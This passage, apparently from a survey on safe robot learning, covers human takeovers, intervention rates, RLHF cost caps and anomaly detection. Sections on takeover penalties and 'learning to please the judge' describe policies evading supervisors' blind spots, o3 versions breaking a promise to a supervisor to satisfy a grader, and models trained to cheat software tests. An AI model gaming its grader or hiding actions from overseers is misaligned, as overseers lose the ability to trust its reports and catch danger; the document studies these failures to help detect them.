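Later comparisons found that HIL-SERL does not always reach 100% success. In their work on UniIntervene, Deng and colleagues tested it on five tasks, and it succeeded in 81% of runs on average. Its success rate was 85% on inserting a memory card, where Luo and colleagues had reported 100%, and 60% on inserting a flexible tube.

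To decide when a robot is stuck, UniIntervene estimates a value V that should rise from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at the end. If e is the expected rise per step, the software calculates

R = (1 − V) × [sum of (e − actual rise) over recent steps],

with older steps counting for less, and starts a recovery when a score based on R is high enough. Suppose e is 0.02 and the robot makes no progress for five steps. Ignoring the reduced weight of older steps, the sum is 0.1. R is then 0.07 if V is 0.3, but only 0.01 if V is 0.9. The software is therefore less likely to step in near the end of a task, which for the tool-passing arm is when the blade is closest to the hand. This is reasonable for a robot that is stuck but would be a poor rule for detecting danger.

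| Method | Success after training | Steps under human control in training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The reduction in human control is large, but the improvement in success is less certain because it amounts to one or two runs out of 20 on each task. In later tests by Lin and colleagues, from the same group, HIL-SERL and UniIntervene both averaged 83.7% success, though UniIntervene needed about a third as much human control.

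With UniIntervene++, a person controlled less than 1% of the steps, but human and automatic assistance together covered 56%. Judging the policy by the human figure alone would greatly overstate how well it could manage without help.

### Supervisors who are inconsistent

Many methods treat the moment of a takeover as a precise label. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested that precision by showing two operators 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the takeovers differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or over three seconds. An arm moving at 20 cm per second travels more than 60 cm in that time.

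If an action only sometimes leads to a takeover, its average return hides that variation. Zhang and colleagues' method, GAINS, instead learns the range of returns that may follow each action. Before acting, it samples several actions from the policy and chooses the one with the highest average return over the lower part of its range.

For example, suppose four similar runs with action A gave returns of 10, 10, 10 and −1, while action B gave 7 every time. A has the higher average, at 7.25. But the lower half of A's returns averages 4.5, compared with 7 for B, so GAINS would choose B.

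Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks. People decided when to intervene, and expert policies supplied the corrective actions. The largest differences between methods were on the two harder tasks, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. On the box task, GAINS succeeded in 94% of runs. The paper reports leads of 67% over HIL-SERL and 44% over RLIF, which penalises the start of each takeover. These figures appear to be percentage points. On the two easier tasks, a method that relies more on imitating the corrections did about as well as GAINS.

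When Zhang and colleagues removed the cautious choice of actions on the box task, success fell by 13.4% and safety violations during training rose by 28 on average. This supports using the lower part of the range. However, they had used GAINS to train the experts for the two harder tasks, so the corrections may have suited GAINS better than the methods it was compared with. On two real tasks with human corrections, GAINS exceeded 90% success within an hour, with any run that needed help counted as a failure.

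### Learning to avoid takeovers

GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also penalises takeovers, and Yin and colleagues' robot hand learned to avoid them. If people step in whenever a robot is dangerous, learning to avoid takeovers makes the robot safer.

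The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the tool-passing arm can carry a knife over the mechanic's hand in 40 steps or round it in 60, and the discount factor is 0.97. The longer route is worth

10 × 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 1.6.

If the supervisor always takes over at step 20 on the shorter route, and the handover still finishes at step 40, that route is worth

10 × 0.97⁴⁰ − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 2.4.

The policy would therefore take the shorter route, even though the supervisor objects every time. A penalty above about 2.5 would reverse this. If the supervisor objects only half the time, the penalty would have to be about 5.

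A larger penalty creates a different problem, because it also rewards the policy for avoiding takeovers in ways that don't improve safety. The policy might move the blade when the arm blocks the supervisor's view, or approach the hand so gradually that no single moment looks alarming. Reinforcement learning could find a human supervisor's blind spots just as it found the blocker's in *Road Runner*. The policy might also become too cautious and barely move the arm, because every handover risks a takeover.

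### What a falling intervention rate means

Teams often report a falling *intervention rate* as a sign of progress. Luo and colleagues define it as the share of steps under human control, averaged over 20 runs. Other researchers count takeovers per run, which can lead to a different conclusion. In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger had fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger but more than twice the share of steps under human control, so a report should give both figures.

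Either figure can fall for reasons that have opposite implications for safety. Suppose that 100 of the arm's first 1,000 handovers become dangerous and the supervisor stops 90 of them. Later, the supervisor takes over in only 45 of 1,000 handovers. Ignoring needless takeovers, here are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Dangerous runs | Takeovers | Dangerous runs that nobody stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
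| The policy is safer | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| The policy avoids triggering takeovers | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| The supervisor is tired | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The intervention rate is 4.5% in all three cases. In two of them, the number of dangerous runs that nobody stopped has risen from 10 to 55.

The supervisor's instructions can also lower the intervention rate. Luo and colleagues had operators intervene often at first and less as the policy improved, so part of the fall in interventions was deliberate. Easier tasks would have the same effect. The policy may also need less help without performing better. When Deng and colleagues added failure prediction to HIL-SERL, human control fell by almost ten percentage points, but the success rate also fell by four points.

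To find out whether the policy is safer, the team should look for danger in the 955 runs without takeovers. If the policy is safer, a random sample of 100 of these runs should contain about 0.5 dangerous ones. If 55 dangerous runs went unstopped, the sample should contain about six, and the chance of finding none is about 0.3%. The reviewer should be someone other than the original supervisor, with information the supervisor lacked, such as force readings, a second camera and the measured distance between blade and hand. Otherwise the reviewer may miss the same dangers.

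If the sample contains dangers the supervisor didn't stop, the team has to find out whether the policy or the supervisor changed. It can mix in recordings of dangerous runs by an earlier policy and ask the supervisor to mark when they would step in, as Zhang and colleagues did with their videos. If the supervisor misses more of these recorded dangers late in a shift than early on, tiredness is a likely cause. If they still catch the old dangers but miss the new ones, the policy has probably moved into a blind spot. The team should then change the camera position or add a sensor before training continues, because further training would reward the policy for staying there.

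Another check is to test the policy without assistance. During training, UniIntervene++ regularly switches off its automatic help for a short period, though a person can still step in for safety. In these periods it measures how far the robot gets along a demonstrated path and how far it strays. The next unassisted period is longer if the robot does well several times in a row, and shorter if it strays too far or someone has to stop it. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate in separate tests rose from zero to 88%. These results are much better evidence of competence than the intervention rate alone. For evidence of safety, the team would also need to count collisions and near misses in the unassisted runs, using a blunt tool and a dummy hand until the count is low enough.

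## Teaching safety through ratings and comparisons

To take over, a supervisor must be watching at the right moment and know how to steer the arm. Judging recordings is easier, because even a mechanic who has never touched the controls can watch two videos of the arm passing a knife and say which handover looked safer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses many such judgements to learn a reward, then trains a policy to maximise it.

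Engineers mostly use RLHF to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, so much of the evidence is about text. The user's question serves as the state and the chatbot's answer as the action.

### Turning comparisons into a score

One mechanic's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4, so teams often ask for comparisons instead of ratings. They then train a neural network, called a *reward model*, to give every handover or answer a score. The standard method assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

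P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

This is the *logistic function*. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If A scores 2 points more than B and the person chose A, the loss is 0.13 and the network changes little. If the person chose B, the loss is 2.13 and training moves the two scores closer together. After enough comparisons, the network can score handovers that nobody has judged.

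Comparisons do not show whether either option was acceptable. Adding 10 points to every score would leave all the differences unchanged, so a reward model can rank two dangerous handovers correctly and still give both a high score.

The policy then learns by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, explain that maximising the score directly tends to make answers worse. Engineers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from its earlier version, as they do when fine-tuning a cloned policy. They call the earlier version the *reference* and train the new policy on

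score − β × ln(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference).

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference loses about 0.7 points.

### Why one score trades harm for benefit

Suppose the raters' overall preferences equal usefulness minus harm. A fast handover that brings the blade close to the wrist has a usefulness of 6 and a harm of 3, so it scores 3. A slow, careful one has a usefulness of 2 and no harm, so it scores 2, and the policy learns the fast one. Counting harm double would reverse the order, but a handover with a usefulness of 9 and the same harm of 3 would then score 3, and the policy would learn it over the careful one. Whatever weight harm is given, a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

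Asking for one overall preference also leaves each rater to decide how much harm a benefit is worth. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time when they gave an overall preference, 69.0% when they judged helpfulness separately and 66.5% when they judged safety separately. Training on the overall preferences made a chatbot notably more helpful but reduced harm much less than training on the separate judgements did.

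### Safe RLHF: a cap and a moving penalty

Safe RLHF dates from 2023, and several later methods build on it. It has three steps:

1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They also compare answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. Engineers train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a separate *cost model* on the harmlessness comparisons. The cost model also learns from the safety labels, which give it a meaningful zero. Answers with a positive cost are probably unsafe, and a cost of 2 implies an 88% chance that a crowdworker would label the answer unsafe.
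3. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a cap.

In the third step, the policy trains on reward − λ × cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the cap and falls while it is below:

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − cap).

In their last round of training, Dai and colleagues started with λ = 1, α = 0.04 and a cap of −3. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the cap. Then ln(new λ) is 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so λ rises to 1.083. If this makes the policy more cautious and the average cost falls to −4, which is 1 below the cap, then ln(new λ) is 0.08 − 0.04 × 1.083 × 1 = 0.037, and λ falls to 1.037.

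These small changes in λ can alter what the policy learns. Suppose an answer offers 3.2 more points of reward than a safer alternative and 3 more points of cost. It comes out ahead by 0.2 when λ is 1, behind by 0.05 when λ is 1.083, and ahead again by 0.09 when λ is 1.037. The cap therefore raises the penalty on the more harmful answer until the average cost looks acceptable, without forbidding that answer.

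The moving penalty worked better than a fixed one. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by the language model GPT-4.

Over three rounds, the share of answers to the test questions that the project's own crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.45%. The cap does not account for all of this drop, because from the second round researchers also attacked the chatbot with hostile questions and added the successful attacks to its training.

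### Why a cap on the average can hide a disaster

Dai and colleagues first aimed to limit the cost of every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) show in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that individual runs can still exceed such a limit. If 90 runs out of 100 have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each, the average is 10. This is well within a limit of 25, even though one run in ten has a cost four times the limit.

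A cap on the average learned cost is even looser, because very safe answers have negative costs that offset harmful ones. If 99 answers have a cost of −4 each and one has a cost of 20, the average is −3.76, which satisfies a cap of −3.

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with costs that came from the simulator instead of human judgements. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average across all runs. One stayed within the budget of 25, with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

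Stricter constraints did not always help. When the robot navigated among dense hazards, four families of constraint reduced its reward almost to zero before its worst runs came within the safety limit. On two simulated movement tasks with speed limits, several methods controlled the worst runs without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on whether the policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and productive. A team therefore cannot assume that adjusting the penalty will remove the worst runs, and it still needs a blocker for catastrophic actions.

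### Successors to Safe RLHF

HC-RLHF, a method by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, adds a final test. It trains the policy under a deliberately pessimistic cap on cost, then measures costs on questions held back from training. It releases the policy only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is below the cap, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the average cost on the held-back questions is 0.2 below the cap, with a standard deviation of 2. With 100 questions, the 95% upper bound is 0.13 above the cap, so the policy fails. With 1,000 questions, the bound is 0.10 below the cap, so the policy passes. In tests on three small language models, HC-RLHF produced safe models with high probability and improved both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

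"Safe" here means that the average of a learned cost score is low enough. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, the safety test will too. A disaster that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 test answers. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a team would have to check which answers score above and below the cap to know what the cap means.

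*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with averages. Its method, RAD, sorts the harm scores of the new policy's answers and those of the reference policy from lowest to highest, then compares the two lists rank by rank. Ideally, the new policy's score would be no higher at any rank. In tests, RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and stayed competitive in helpfulness.

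RAD's training constraint is weaker than this ideal, because it adds up the improvements without subtracting the cost increases at ranks where the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference's costs are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the new policy's are −3, −2, 0 and 9. The improvements of 3, 3 and 2 average 2 over the four ranks, which would satisfy a required improvement of 1, although the worst cost has risen by half. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure alone does not guarantee improvement at every rank. They also offer a version that weights the highest costs more heavily, which would be the better choice for a team worried about rare disasters.

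Other work applies the trade-off between reward and cost in new settings. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the language model generates an answer, without changing the model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that also take images.

### Drawing comparisons from takeovers

When a supervisor takes over from a robot, they reject the action it was about to take and choose another, so the takeover already provides a comparison. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these comparisons to train a robot arm. The software stores both actions from each moment of human control and trains the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

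A second network, the *gate*, decides how strongly this preference should count in each state. In states where a person intervened, its target is the logistic function of

(estimated value of the person's action) − (estimated value of the policy's current action).

If the person's action is worth 0.9 and the policy's 0.5, the target is 0.60. If the policy has since improved and its action is worth 1.0, the target falls to 0.48. In other states, training pushes the gate towards zero, so that a correction near a hazard does not distort behaviour elsewhere.

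Mo and colleagues tested the finished policies on three tasks without human help. SILRI, one of the methods they compared, trains an extra policy to imitate the supervisor.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

In a further test on the sandbag task, which matters more for safety, supervisors moved the robot away from danger without also moving it towards the goal, as a worried person might. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. When corrections are good for safety but poor for the task, treating them as preferences seems to reduce the drop in success.

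*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the undeserved credit a policy gets when a person rescues a run. Its method, PACT, looks for a stretch before the takeover where progress went backwards. If the value estimate at the takeover is higher for the robot's action than for the person's, PACT lowers the estimates for that stretch, with the largest reductions near its end. Across five real tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%.

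Both groups measured success, time and human control, but neither counted unsafe events. Mo and colleagues show that a policy trained without the preferences tended to approach the bell from the side, where it could tip the bell over, but this one example doesn't establish how often collisions happen.

### Volunteered and requested feedback

People who work beside a robot can also rate it while they work. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies that trained robots this way and measured effects on both the robot and the person. Most of the studies were small, and only one measured whether people felt safe.

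In their own experiment, 44 people in a virtual workshop sorted crates that a humanoid robot delivered. A question asked whether the robot kept "sufficient distance" from people and other robots, and participants answered with a thumbs up or down. The question appeared after every third crate for 21 of them, while the other 23 opened it whenever they wanted. Afterwards, everyone completed a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

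| | Requested | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share that were positive | 93% | 78% |

Volunteered ratings reflected the questionnaire answers on perceived safety much better than requested ratings did. The difference in negative ratings may explain this. In the table, participants who volunteered feedback gave roughly 1.2 negative ratings each, compared with 0.6 for those who answered requests, so the extra requested ratings were mostly approval. A person who felt uneasy at one moment may have had nothing to complain about when the question appeared.

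The design may have exaggerated the difference. Requests arrived just as the robot completed a delivery, which could have encouraged a positive answer. An automatic stop also prevented collisions, so participants could reasonably call any distance sufficient. Coroiu and colleagues did not train a robot on the ratings, so it is unknown whether volunteered feedback would produce a safer robot.

Relying on people to volunteer feedback also has a drawback, because silence is ambiguous. The researchers had to exclude four people who gave no feedback. A workshop could let mechanics complain at any time and also ask them for a rating soon after each close approach, while the memory is fresh.

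### Feeling safe and being safe

Coroiu and colleagues also calculated the *time to collision*, which is how long two things would take to meet if they kept moving as they were. An arm 40 cm from a hand and approaching at 20 cm per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Volunteered ratings may have tracked this measure of danger slightly better than requested ones, but the evidence was weak.

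People cannot rate a danger they do not notice. If a robot arm swings a knife behind a mechanic's back, the mechanic may feel safe. A slow arm with a blunt tool may frighten a new employee even though it cannot hurt anyone. That fear still matters because it can make the work unpleasant and less efficient, but reducing it is a different goal from preventing injuries.

Like a policy penalised for takeovers, a policy trained only on how safe people feel could improve its score without becoming safer, for example by keeping the blade out of sight. Ratings are a good way to teach a robot arm how people like to be approached. Limits on distance, speed and force should come from measurements, and a safety filter should enforce them whatever the ratings are. Constraints inferred from demonstrations can suggest limits that nobody has written down.

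### Learning to please the judge

Hiding the blade would be one example of a general kind of failure, in which a policy learns what its judge approves of instead of what the judge is trying to measure. This is hard to detect because a policy that has learned either one behaves the same way whenever the judge is right.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them in language models. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The *grader* is whatever scores the model's output, and in this study it was automatic software. Their method has three steps:

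1. Generate thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, that present invented facts. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what each party prefers and never how a model behaves, so that the copies have no behaviour to imitate.
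3. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they do what the grader supposedly rewards.

The documents need to name two parties with opposite preferences. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might infer that users wanted the same thing and change its behaviour to serve the users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the task itself, because a model might then realise it was being tested.

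They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that did not include safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
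| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looked very honest when its training documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty. A team that saw only the 9% could have concluded that further training made the model more trustworthy.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the same work, reports a similar trend for harmless matters of programming style. The grader's influence grew over four saved versions, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four settings. In another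 check, training a model to cheat on software tests raised the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but the trend comes from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Applying this evidence to human judges requires a further inference. People are less consistent than grading software, which may make them harder to predict, but they also miss things that software would record.

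### Making the judge harder to fool

One response is to use several different judges. If each of three reviewers overlooks a near miss 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three overlook it only 0.8% of the time. This advantage disappears if they all rely on the same camera view. Even with independent judges, Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its graders gets full marks, so training does not correct it.

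Audits against real outcomes, such as the distance measurements that help to explain a falling intervention rate, can reveal this problem. If the average rating rises while the number of close passes per 100 highly rated handovers goes from two to nine, the policy is probably learning to get high ratings without making handovers safer. The team should keep these measurements out of the reward, because otherwise the policy will be trained to score well on the audit too. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing saved versions throughout training instead of waiting until a model is in use. Their experiments did not test whether audits or varied judges would have prevented the reward-seeking they found.

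A team can also limit how far training optimises the score by stopping early or by penalising distance from the reference model. The penalty works best against small errors in the reward model. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, if an error added 3 points to some type of answer, training would keep favouring that type until it was about ten trillion times as likely as before.

Dai and colleagues describe using the policy from one round of training as the reference for the next, which weakens the limit further. But their starting model gave harmful answers to more than half of the test questions, so keeping it as the reference, with a strong penalty for moving away from it, would have preserved much of the harmful behavior.

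## Building an anomaly detector from examples of success

A policy trained on human demonstrations, corrections and ratings will still sometimes fail in use, so the tool-passing arm needs a way to detect when a handover is going wrong. Many detectors learn only from successful runs, an approach researchers call *one-class detection*.

### Why start from successes

A team rarely has enough recorded failures to train a classifier on them, and even harmless failures take time to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project that needed about 2,000 robot runs to train a failure classifier. Such a collection would still be incomplete, because one policy can fail in many ways. In the paper, a policy that was supposed to put a square nut on a peg sometimes dropped the nut too early or too late, left it tilted at various angles,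 or never picked it up.

Careful supervision also makes failures harder to record. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) had at most 11 failures of one task and 14 of another from a physical robot. The operator stopped each failing attempt early, so its recording covered only about two seconds after things went wrong.

The usual procedure therefore relies on successful runs, which a team already has, and takes three steps:

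1. Use some of the successful runs to build a score that rises as the present moment becomes less like them.
2. Compute the score on other successful runs and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.
3. Compute the score continuously while the robot works, and raise an alarm when it exceeds the threshold.

### Four kinds of score

A *data density* score measures how sparse the training data are around the current observation. If most recordings show an open hand 30 cm from the gripper, a closed fist at 5 cm resembles almost none of them and scores high. In Xu and colleagues' version, logpZO, a network learns to convert normal observations into random numbers near zero. It tends to convert unfamiliar observations into numbers further from zero, and the score is the squared distance from zero.

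The doubt score in HG-DAgger is based on *disagreement between models*, which tends to rise where training data are scarce. Running several large networks is slow, so *random network distillation* (RND) uses two. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to copy the first's output on successful runs. On unfamiliar inputs, the second network's output matches the first's poorly.

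A third kind of score uses the policy's *internal features*, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far these are from their training average, in units of their normal variation. If the features vary independently, its square is the sum over all features of

((value − average) / standard deviation)².

A feature that normally varies by 10 adds 1 to this sum when it is 10 away from its average. A feature that normally varies by 1 adds 25 when it is only 5 away.

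The fourth kind is *inconsistency between successive plans*. Suppose the arm plans 50 movements, carries out the first 10 and then plans again. The old and new plans overlap for 40 movements, and the score is the average gap between them. A policy that plans to pass the hand on the left, then on the right, then on the left again is probably failing. One change of plan may be harmless, so detectors often average this score over time.

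### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the highest score in each held-out run, called its *peak*. With n successful runs and a target false alarm rate of α, engineers sort the peaks from smallest to largest and use the one at position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th smallest peak. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions as these 99, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the peaks are ranked. Only the top five positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

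With 19 runs, the formula selects the highest peak. With 18, it still gives the 19th smallest peak, which does not exist, so no finite threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Xu and colleagues had fewer than 19 successful runs for setting the width of their alarm band in five of their eight real-robot configurations. With 12 runs, even a threshold at the highest peak guarantees only a rate of at most 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

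The choice to use peaks instead of individual moments matters. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) built a detector for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When they blacked out part of the image, the detector ranked the steps just before a failure above other steps about 97% of the time. But they had set the threshold at the 95th percentile of individual steps, and the detector raised 3.32 separate alarms per run on unaltered images, so many that an operator would soon ignore them.

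The guarantee has several limits:

- It is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, the true false alarm rate for one particular threshold will usually lie between about 2% and 10%.
- It assumes that conditions stay the same. If the calibration runs took place in summer, low winter sun can raise the scores of perfectly good handovers.
- It applies to one detector at a time. If a team uses two detectors with a 5% bound each and responds to either, the combined bound is 10%. Restoring 5% means calibrating each at 2.5%, which takes at least 39 runs.
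- It does not cover misses. A score made of random noise would pass calibration, flag 5% of successes and miss about 95% of failures.

### Thresholds that change during a run

Even in successful runs, anomaly scores often rise at particular stages, such as when the gripper closes on a tool. A constant threshold high enough for those stages is too lenient for the rest of the run.

Xu and colleagues use a threshold that varies with time. They take the average score at each time step from one group of successful runs, along with a measure s of how much the scores normally vary at that step. In a second group, they find each run's largest rise above the average, in units of s. Conformal calibration on these rises gives a multiplier h, and the threshold at each step is

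average + h × s.

Suppose h is 1.5. While the arm approaches the rack, the average is 2 and s is 1, so the threshold is 3.5. While it grips the tool, the average is 6 and s is 3, so the threshold is 10.5. A score of 8 raises an alarm during the approach but not during the grip.

In the nut-and-peg task, switching one score from a constant to a varying threshold reduced the average detection time from 352 steps to 119. Successful runs took 151 steps on average, so with the constant threshold, detection usually came after the robot should have finished. But a varying threshold works well only if runs proceed at a similar pace. If the mechanic pauses for ten seconds before taking the tool, the software compares the waiting arm with recordings in which the arm has already let go.

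### What FAIL-Detect found

Xu and colleagues used their system, FAIL-Detect, to compare nine scores on four simulated tasks: putting a nut on a peg, moving a can, assembling a frame and passing a hammer between two robot arms. They also tested a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they moved the simulated camera 10 cm during a run, started with a crumpled towel next to a spatula, or replaced the white and grey cleaning towels with a green one.

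Two of the nine scores measured data density and two estimated the uncertainty of a prediction. Another two, including RND, used networks that learn what successful runs look like without modelling their density. The others measured distance from clusters of training data, smoothness of movement, and inconsistency between successive plans. Computing the last of these, STAC, requires sampling 256 possible plans at every step.

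*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. With the best anomaly score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are a little higher than a team should expect, because it has to choose a score before it knows which will do best. A detector with 76% balanced accuracy and a 5% false alarm rate would miss 43% of failures.

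logpZO was the most consistent. It ranked among the top three scores in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation, compared with 10 for RND and 9 for STAC. On average it raised alarms before a successful run would have ended, while STAC was nearly always later than that. logpZO also took at most 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC.

In tests on the real robot, Xu and colleagues set thresholds under normal conditions and then started with the crumpled or green towel. Some scores flagged nearly every run, including the successes. Thresholds from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but a team cannot collect such runs for a change it has not foreseen. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. That is a fair point about quality, but the detector would still be useless to a supervisor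 who has to answer every alarm.

### A clock can pass for a detector

Many experiments stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let failures continue to a time limit. Suppose successful handovers take about 100 steps and failed ones always run to 200. An alarm that goes off at step 120 would catch every failure and flag very few successes, without using a camera.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a clock through the same calibration as FIPER, a detector that combines RND with a measure of how much the robot's possible actions vary. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 97% and FIPER 71%. When they compared only runs still in progress a quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's accuracy on that task fell to 53%, close to guessing.

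They then collected 816 new simulated runs and changed only the rule for ending them. The clock's balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 96.5%, which is convincing evidence that the stopping rule alone can produce a high score.

A team can calculate how well a clock could do before it builds a detector. The highest balanced accuracy available from time alone is

½(1 + D),

where D is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successes that have ended and the share of failures that have ended. If 95% of successful handovers and no failed ones have ended by step 120, D is at least 0.95 and a clock can reach at least 97.5%. Li and colleagues found a ceiling of 76% or more in 21 of 25 published sets of runs.

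FIPER did better on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, where the clock never significantly beat it. Elapsed time is also legitimate information, since a handover that takes twice as long as usual may well be going wrong, but a workshop can measure it without a neural network. Xu and colleagues did not compare their scores with a clock, so it is unclear how much of FAIL-Detect's accuracy depends on time.

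### Robots that follow written instructions

*Vision-language-action models*, or VLAs, control a robot from camera images and an instruction such as "put the knife in the bowl". One model may perform dozens of tasks, so its anomaly detector has to work across all of them. Three systems from 2026 approach this differently.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when either of two scores exceeds its threshold: the Mahalanobis distance in the model's last layer of features, or the inconsistency between successive plans. The paper tests this method with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks and a large set of simulated ones. Plan inconsistency worked well when the robot's movements became jerky, while feature distance was better at catching a robot that repeated the same failed attempt. Only the combination ranked among the best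 three methods on nearly every task, and it added at most 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

Those rankings were based on all possible thresholds, but in practice a team has to choose one. Seligmann and colleagues also reported results with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate. For two of the real tasks, the table shows the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successes flagged.

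| Task and model | Feature distance | Plan inconsistency | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 7% / 0% | 47% / 0% | 52% / 0% |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 3% / 0% | 82% / 14% | 82% / 14% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% / 7% | 40% / 0% | 96% / 7% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 61% / 12% | 50% / 25% | 69% / 33% |

The same score caught 96% of failures in one row and 3% in another. Seligmann and colleagues had only 20 successful runs for calibration. With that few runs and a 5% target, the conformal formula sets the threshold at the highest peak, so one odd run can raise it and make the detector miss most failures. The last row also shows that combining detectors can add false alarms.

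**Progress Probes** measure whether the robot is falling behind. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, labelled each moment of a successful demonstration with the fraction of the run remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They then fitted a linear formula that reads this fraction from the internal features of π0.5. The score is

(fraction that the probe reads) − (1 − elapsed time / average length of a success).

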